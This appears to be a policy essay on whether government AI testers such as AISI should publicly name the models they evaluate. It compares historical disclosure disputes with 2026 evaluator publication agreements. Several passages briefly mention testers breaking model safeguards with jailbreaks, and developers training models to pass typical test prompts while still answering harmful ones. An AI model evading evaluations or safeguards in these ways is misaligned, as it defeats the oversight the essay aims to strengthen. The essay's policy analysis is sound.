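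In 1931 the Bureau published a circular on battery additives, which were powders and liquids that were supposed to revive old car batteries. The Bureau had tested more than a dozen and found that none worked, but the circular didn't name them. In the late 1940s a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling a new additive called AD-X2. His advertising claimed that the Bureau's criticism didn't apply to AD-X2 because the Bureau had never tested it.

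By then the Bureau had in fact tested AD-X2, in January 1949, and had seen no reason to change its view. It didn't publish the result because that would have meant identifying a commercial product, so Ritchie could go on making the claim. Similarly, AISI says it broke every system it tested, but a salesperson can tell customers that the product on offer wasn't among them, and the customers can't check.

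In July 1950 the Bureau finally allowed a business group that campaigned against misleading advertising to name AD-X2 in public. The group published the finding in August and sent out 50,000 copies. At first this helped Ritchie, as *Newsweek* ran a favourable article, other magazines followed, and his sales soared. In January 1951 the Bureau published a detailed report and publicised it widely. The report identified AD-X2 only as "mixture C", but interested readers could easily work out what it was. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last. Pressure from battery manufacturers, which made magazines reluctant to carry his advertisements, may also have contributed.

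Once the product was named, Ritchie could dispute the result in detail. He complained that the testers had not followed his instructions. In 1952 the Bureau used a test designed by his own scientific consultant and again found no benefit. An AI developer could similarly dispute a named result, for instance by saying that the testers used poor prompts, and the testers could then repeat the test with the developer's settings.

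The dispute also shows why testers might fear naming a product. Ritchie's distributors got 28 senators and a congressman to write to the Bureau in the second half of 1951. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign in March 1953. Schooley writes in *Allen V. Astin* that nearly 400 staff threatened to leave as well. Weeks let Astin return while a committee of scientists reviewed the Bureau's work, and confirmed in August that he would stay. Using a code for AD-X2 had not protected the Bureau, which had still not named the product in any of its own publications when Astin was forced to resign.

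AI models differ from battery additives in ways that affect both lessons. AD-X2 was mostly a mixture of two common salts that the Bureau had tested many times, so the Bureau could reasonably expect it to fail like the others. AI safeguards depend heavily on each developer's effort, so results for some models are a weaker guide to an untested one. The Bureau also didn't need Ritchie's goodwill, since anyone could get a packet of AD-X2.

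A named result can mislead buyers once it is out of date, as happened in an earlier dispute over a waterproof paint called Aquella. In 1942 the Bureau tested the paint on four walls over one summer and rated two of them "excellent". After about eight months in the weather, it rated three of the walls "good" and one "poor". In 1944 a New York City board approved the paint and published the first report in full, without the later ratings. Articles praising Aquella appeared in *Forbes* and *Reader's Digest*, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau about it.

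The Bureau could have prevented much of this by marking the first report as preliminary and sending the second to everyone who had the first. AI testers have a harder job, because the product keeps changing. AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. By that autumn, a buyer relying on the spring report would have been reading about a model OpenAI had already replaced twice.

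### The hearing aids

In 1969, a court considered whether publishing named test results would mislead buyers or drive manufacturers away. The Veterans Administration (VA) tested hearing aids each year to decide which to buy for veterans. Manufacturers sent free samples, and the VA combined its measurements into a "quality point score" for each model. It disclosed each model's results only to its manufacturer. Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued to get the 1968 results.

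In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), Judge Croake held that no exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act covered the VA's test data. The VA had produced the data itself, so it had not "obtained" them from the manufacturers, even though they had supplied the samples.

Croake then weighed the benefits of releasing each kind of record against the harm. He ordered the VA to release the raw measurements, which would mean little to most people but would help hearing specialists. He let it withhold the overall scores, because buyers could easily assume that the top model was best for them, even though people have different kinds of hearing loss. Salespeople might also have presented a high score as a government recommendation. He also let the VA keep its scoring formula secret, since manufacturers might have started designing hearing aids to do well in the test.

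The VA had also argued that manufacturers would submit fewer models if it published the overall scores. Croake found no concrete evidence for this. Some manufacturers had said they supported confidentiality, but none had said it would hold back products. If they did, the VA could buy its own samples for less than $100,000.

The ruling is a weak precedent for withholding scores. According to Anderson, an appeal judge in the later case, Consumers Union challenged that part of the decision, but the appeal court dismissed the case as moot. Other federal courts later disagreed about whether a judge may withhold records that no exemption covers.

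Its reasoning about buyers still applies to AI. A single safety ranking could lead a bank to choose a model that is excellent at refusing questions about viruses but poor at protecting customers' data. The finding about manufacturers applies less well. The VA could buy the same hearing aids as anyone else, and manufacturers had a reason to take part because it was a large customer. AISI can't buy an unreleased model or one with the safeguards removed.

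### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County provides some of the best-known evidence on what happens when a government starts publishing named results. Its inspectors had checked restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, the county introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illnesses fell by 20 percent. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants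 had become cleaner because customers had started to respond to hygiene.

Later research casts doubt on the illness figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness there was already falling. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but agreed that the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, so this comparison can't show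 whether the cards prevented any illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue result is still good evidence that customers will use a simple grade. The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret because inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to show that the improvement was real.

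Customers can also read too much into a grade. Kang found in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* that New York restaurants with an A also had higher ratings for food, decor and service, which the inspectors had not graded. An A was more strongly linked to high ratings than the underlying inspection score was, which suggests that the letter itself influenced people, though better restaurants may also be cleaner. Grades can be unreliable too. In *Fudging the Nudge*, the legal scholar Daniel Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be dependable.

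AI models would be harder to grade than restaurants. Los Angeles inspectors could enter any restaurant and visited about twice a year on average, while AI testers depend on developers for access to some models and may have several new versions to test in the same period. Customers may also have less reason to pay for AI safeguards, since many safeguards protect strangers, whereas a clean kitchen protects the people who eat there.

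Leslie warned against applying the results everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grades would not work as well for health insurers, because customers want different things from them and the insurers might change their behaviour to suit the criteria. AI developers could do the same by training a model to refuse the kinds of request a tester usually tries. The grade would then improve even if the model still answered harmful requests the tester had not thought of.

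## What arrangements lie between anonymity and full naming?

A tester can withhold a model's name temporarily or only from some readers. In autumn 2026, several independent evaluators negotiated publication terms with Anthropic and OpenAI that show how some possible compromises work.

### The terms that independent evaluators got

METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, got the best terms at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted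 material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety decisions is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. But SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval before it can publish.

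The companies had wanted more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings without it. Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its talks.

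OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), prohibit OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the deal.

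A right to publish helps less when evaluators can't see much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

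A report can also name the company but redact much of the evidence, so that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because the company was using AI in its research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

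That report came from an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the programme for embedded evaluators, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The narrower redactions promised to METR's embedded staff may therefore remove less evidence, but METR has not yet published a report that shows this.

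### What a government tester could copy

AISI could write most of these publication terms into its own agreements without a new law. The right to disclose restrictions would be especially useful. AISI's report on Mythos Preview did not say whether Anthropic had approved it. Under terms like METR's, AISI could have stated whether Anthropic had asked for changes and whether those changes affected the conclusions.

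Apollo's rule about unfavourable findings would help too. Once a model is on sale, its name is public, so a developer that wanted AISI to withhold the name would need a better reason than embarrassment, such as a weakness it had not yet fixed.

But the companies and their evaluators were negotiating over evidence rather than names, since readers already know that METR's report is about Anthropic and that Apollo's will be about OpenAI. AISI, however, often tests several developers' models together, and a developer might mind being ranked below a competitor more than being criticized.

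METR dealt with that problem earlier in the year, when it assessed four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, let the companies approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote one public report that avoided inviting comparisons between them. Companies could also withdraw without any public announcement. These concessions made participation easier, but they resemble AISI's existing practice and have some of the same drawbacks.

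AISI also has less bargaining power than METR, which can walk away from a bad agreement and explain why. AISI has to keep ministers informed about the most advanced models, so it may accept poor publication terms to keep testing.

### One pseudonym across reports

AISI could keep a private register that gives each tested version a permanent label, and use that label in every publication. If the International Network used the same register, readers could tell whether the "Model B" in its agent tests was the "Model B" that resisted AISI's expert for seven hours. Researchers could then combine results from different reports, and developers would still have some protection from lost sales.

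A code letter for each developer would make the results even more useful. If AISI had used such letters in its 40-fold comparison, readers would have known whether one company had improved ("C1" and "C2") or the two systems came from different companies ("C1" and "F1").

In its November report, METR named Anthropic but used codenames for its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR called three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and said when each had finished training. Anthropic had supplied these codenames, and METR understood that the company used different ones internally, so a leaked internal name alone would not show which model METR was describing.

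The main weakness of a permanent pseudonym is that clues accumulate. Suppose 16 models could fit a label, and each new report contains a detail that rules out half of the remaining candidates. Only one is left after the fourth report. Whoever identifies the model can then attach its name to every earlier result. A permanent label is more useful than one that changes with each document, but it won't protect a developer for as long.

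### Names for released products only

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes its agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only about released models.

A government tester could follow a similar rule and name every model that the public can use or download. Companies could keep their launch plans confidential, and customers would get information about the products they can choose. Under this rule, AISI would have named all five models in its May 2024 results, and the International Network would have named the open models in its agent tests.

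Many tests take place before launch, so the tester would sometimes have to wait for the release and then explain how the tested version differed from the released one.

Some models are never released. A developer may use its most capable system only for its own research, and under Transluce's terms the public would not see the results for such a system. A tester can avoid this with METR's approach from November, which is to name the developer and use a pseudonym for the model. Parliament could then ask the right company about the risk without learning a product's name or launch date.

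### Names after a delay

People who find security flaws in software often tell the maker privately and agree to wait, commonly for 90 days, before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason not to delay. An AI tester could publish a result straight away using a pseudonym for the model, then name the model when the developer fixes the weakness or the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

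The tester needs the deadline because a developer could otherwise prevent its name from being published by not fixing the weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix weaknesses before publication.

A fix for a jailbreak is harder to verify than a fix for an ordinary software bug. A developer might block the exact prompts in AISI's report while the same method still worked with different wording, so AISI would have to try variations on the attack before it recorded the weakness as fixed. If the weakness could help someone make a biological weapon, AISI might also need to extend the deadline, and it could say publicly that it had done so without naming the model.

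Ninety days is a long time to withhold a model's name, because new AI models come out so quickly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has assessed and dates its work on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026. If METR had waited 90 days from then to name the model, it would have done so on 24 September, the month in which AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra. Buyers would have received the warning at about the time they were moving to the next model. The name would still have been useful to anyone judging OpenAI's record, but a tester that wants to help customers should use the shortest delay that allows a proper repair. Results that reveal no weakness don't need to be delayed for security reasons.

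### Names with a right of reply

Before naming a model, a tester could send the developer a draft and give it, say, two weeks to point out errors and write a response. The tester would correct any real mistakes and publish the response alongside the result. If the developer didn't answer in time, the tester would publish anyway.

A right of reply addresses the worry about unequal tests better than anonymity does, because the developer can explain what the tester got wrong. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 without the protections that Z.ai may add to its own service. With a right of reply, Z.ai could have described any such protections next to CAISI's scores, and customers of the service could have judged whether the results applied to them.

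Developers should have a right to reply to a report, but they must not be able to block its publication. SecureBio can't publish its review if Anthropic refuses permission, whereas McCandlish could only respond publicly to METR's November report. He agreed with many of its conclusions and defended the redactions, though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Readers could weigh his defence against METR's account of what was missing.

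The reply does little to help a developer whose product did fail. The developer may still lose sales, and attackers may still learn which product to try first.

### Names given in confidence

A tester could give the names and full results to regulators or legislators who agree to keep them private. The public would learn little directly, but someone outside the testing body could check whether it had examined the right models and whether developers had fixed the models' weaknesses.

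Anthropic and a House of Commons committee have been arguing over a similar arrangement. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked the company for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, on the grounds that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish information does not rule out showing it privately to a committee that has to scrutinise the risks.

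Byrne's argument is good, since a private copy would not give competitors the information unless it leaked. It would be even stronger if he were asking AISI which models were behind its anonymous results, because the government already has the list, and the names are much less valuable to a competitor than the methods a company uses to speed up its research. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is a precedent, since its members see secret material from the spy agencies and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed.

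Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governing structure. A government tester should choose a recipient that doesn't answer to the developer or to the minister responsible for the tests.

Committee members could say in public that they were dissatisfied with a developer's response, but they couldn't tell a constituent which chatbot to avoid.

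### A public list of models tested

METR's list shows how little a tester needs to disclose to establish that a test took place. It gives each model's name, a date and a label, either "Partnership" (as for GPT-5.6 Sol) or "No company involvement" (as for DeepSeek-R1). AISI could publish the same details without any scores, and add the version tested and the broad subject of each test, such as hacking or biology.

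With such a list, Parliament would not have had to ask whether AISI had assessed Grok. If Grok had been missing, MPs could have asked why. If it had been listed with only "hacking" beside it, they would have known that AISI had not tested its ability to alter photographs.

Ministers already name some of the models AISI has tested. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister confirmed that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. A regularly published list of tested models would also include those that are awkward to disclose. AISI could leave models off the list until their launch to avoid revealing a company's plans.

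The list would make anonymous results somewhat easier to identify. In the earlier example of four equally likely candidates, a guess would be right 25 percent of the time instead of 20, because the reader would know that the right model was among them. But it would also clear every developer whose models were not on it, and those developers currently cannot prove that a bad result isn't theirs.

Salespeople might present a model's place on the list as a government endorsement. AISI could state beside the list that testing a model doesn't mean approving it, but some customers would probably miss the warning.

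### What a legal power would change

Britain has debated whether to make testing before release compulsory. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, eWeek reported. In the Lords debate three weeks earlier, a member asked the government to give AISI the power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The member said AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's new models and the company had released them anyway. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

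The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that the government put AISI on a statutory basis. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported that the government's response did not commit to this or to a dedicated AI bill. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows the prime minister, Andy Burnham, still taking a mainly voluntary approach at the start of December. He wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

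A developer can sincerely support compulsory testing and still want to control who sees the results. Amodei has asked for stronger rules than the British government has promised. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the end of November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let governments block risky training. In the same week, his company refused to show Byrne's committee the evidence from an outside assessment.

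A legal power to demand models would largely remove testers' fear of losing access if they name a developer. Developers could still cooperate as little as possible, so the law would have to specify when testers get a model, for how long and with which safeguards off. It would also have to specify whether testers examine only the model or, as eWeek suggests, an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

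British law might not secure early access to American models. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but if the White House told a company not to share a model abroad, the company could launch it in Britain later.

Compelling companies to cooperate doesn't by itself make the results public. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not require the AI Office to publish its findings. A badly written law could even make names harder to obtain. Laws that let public bodies demand information from companies often restrict what those bodies can disclose, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything another law forbids an authority to release.

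Parliament would therefore need to create a separate duty to publish. The duty could require AISI to name, within a fixed time, each released model it has tested, unless it gives one of a short list of reasons for waiting. It would bind ministers as well as developers, whereas a power to demand models would not have stopped the White House from halting CAISI's publications.

Testers can combine these arrangements, since each deals with different reasons for secrecy and different costs:

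| Arrangement | Reason for secrecy it respects | Cost it reduces | Main cost left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pseudonym across reports | lost sales, access | readers can't connect results | customers can't use them |
| Names for released products only | confidentiality before launch | customers can't compare products | internal models stay hidden |
| Names after a fix or a deadline | security | developers can leave weaknesses unfixed unnoticed | warnings may come late |
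| Names with a right of reply | unequal tests | nobody can question the developer | sales may still fall |
| Names given in confidence | lost sales, security | legislators can't check the tester | customers learn nothing |
| Public list without scores | lost sales, security | nobody knows whether a test took place | results stay hidden |
| Legal power to test | none, but it largely removes the fear of losing access | developers can refuse tests | results may stay secret |
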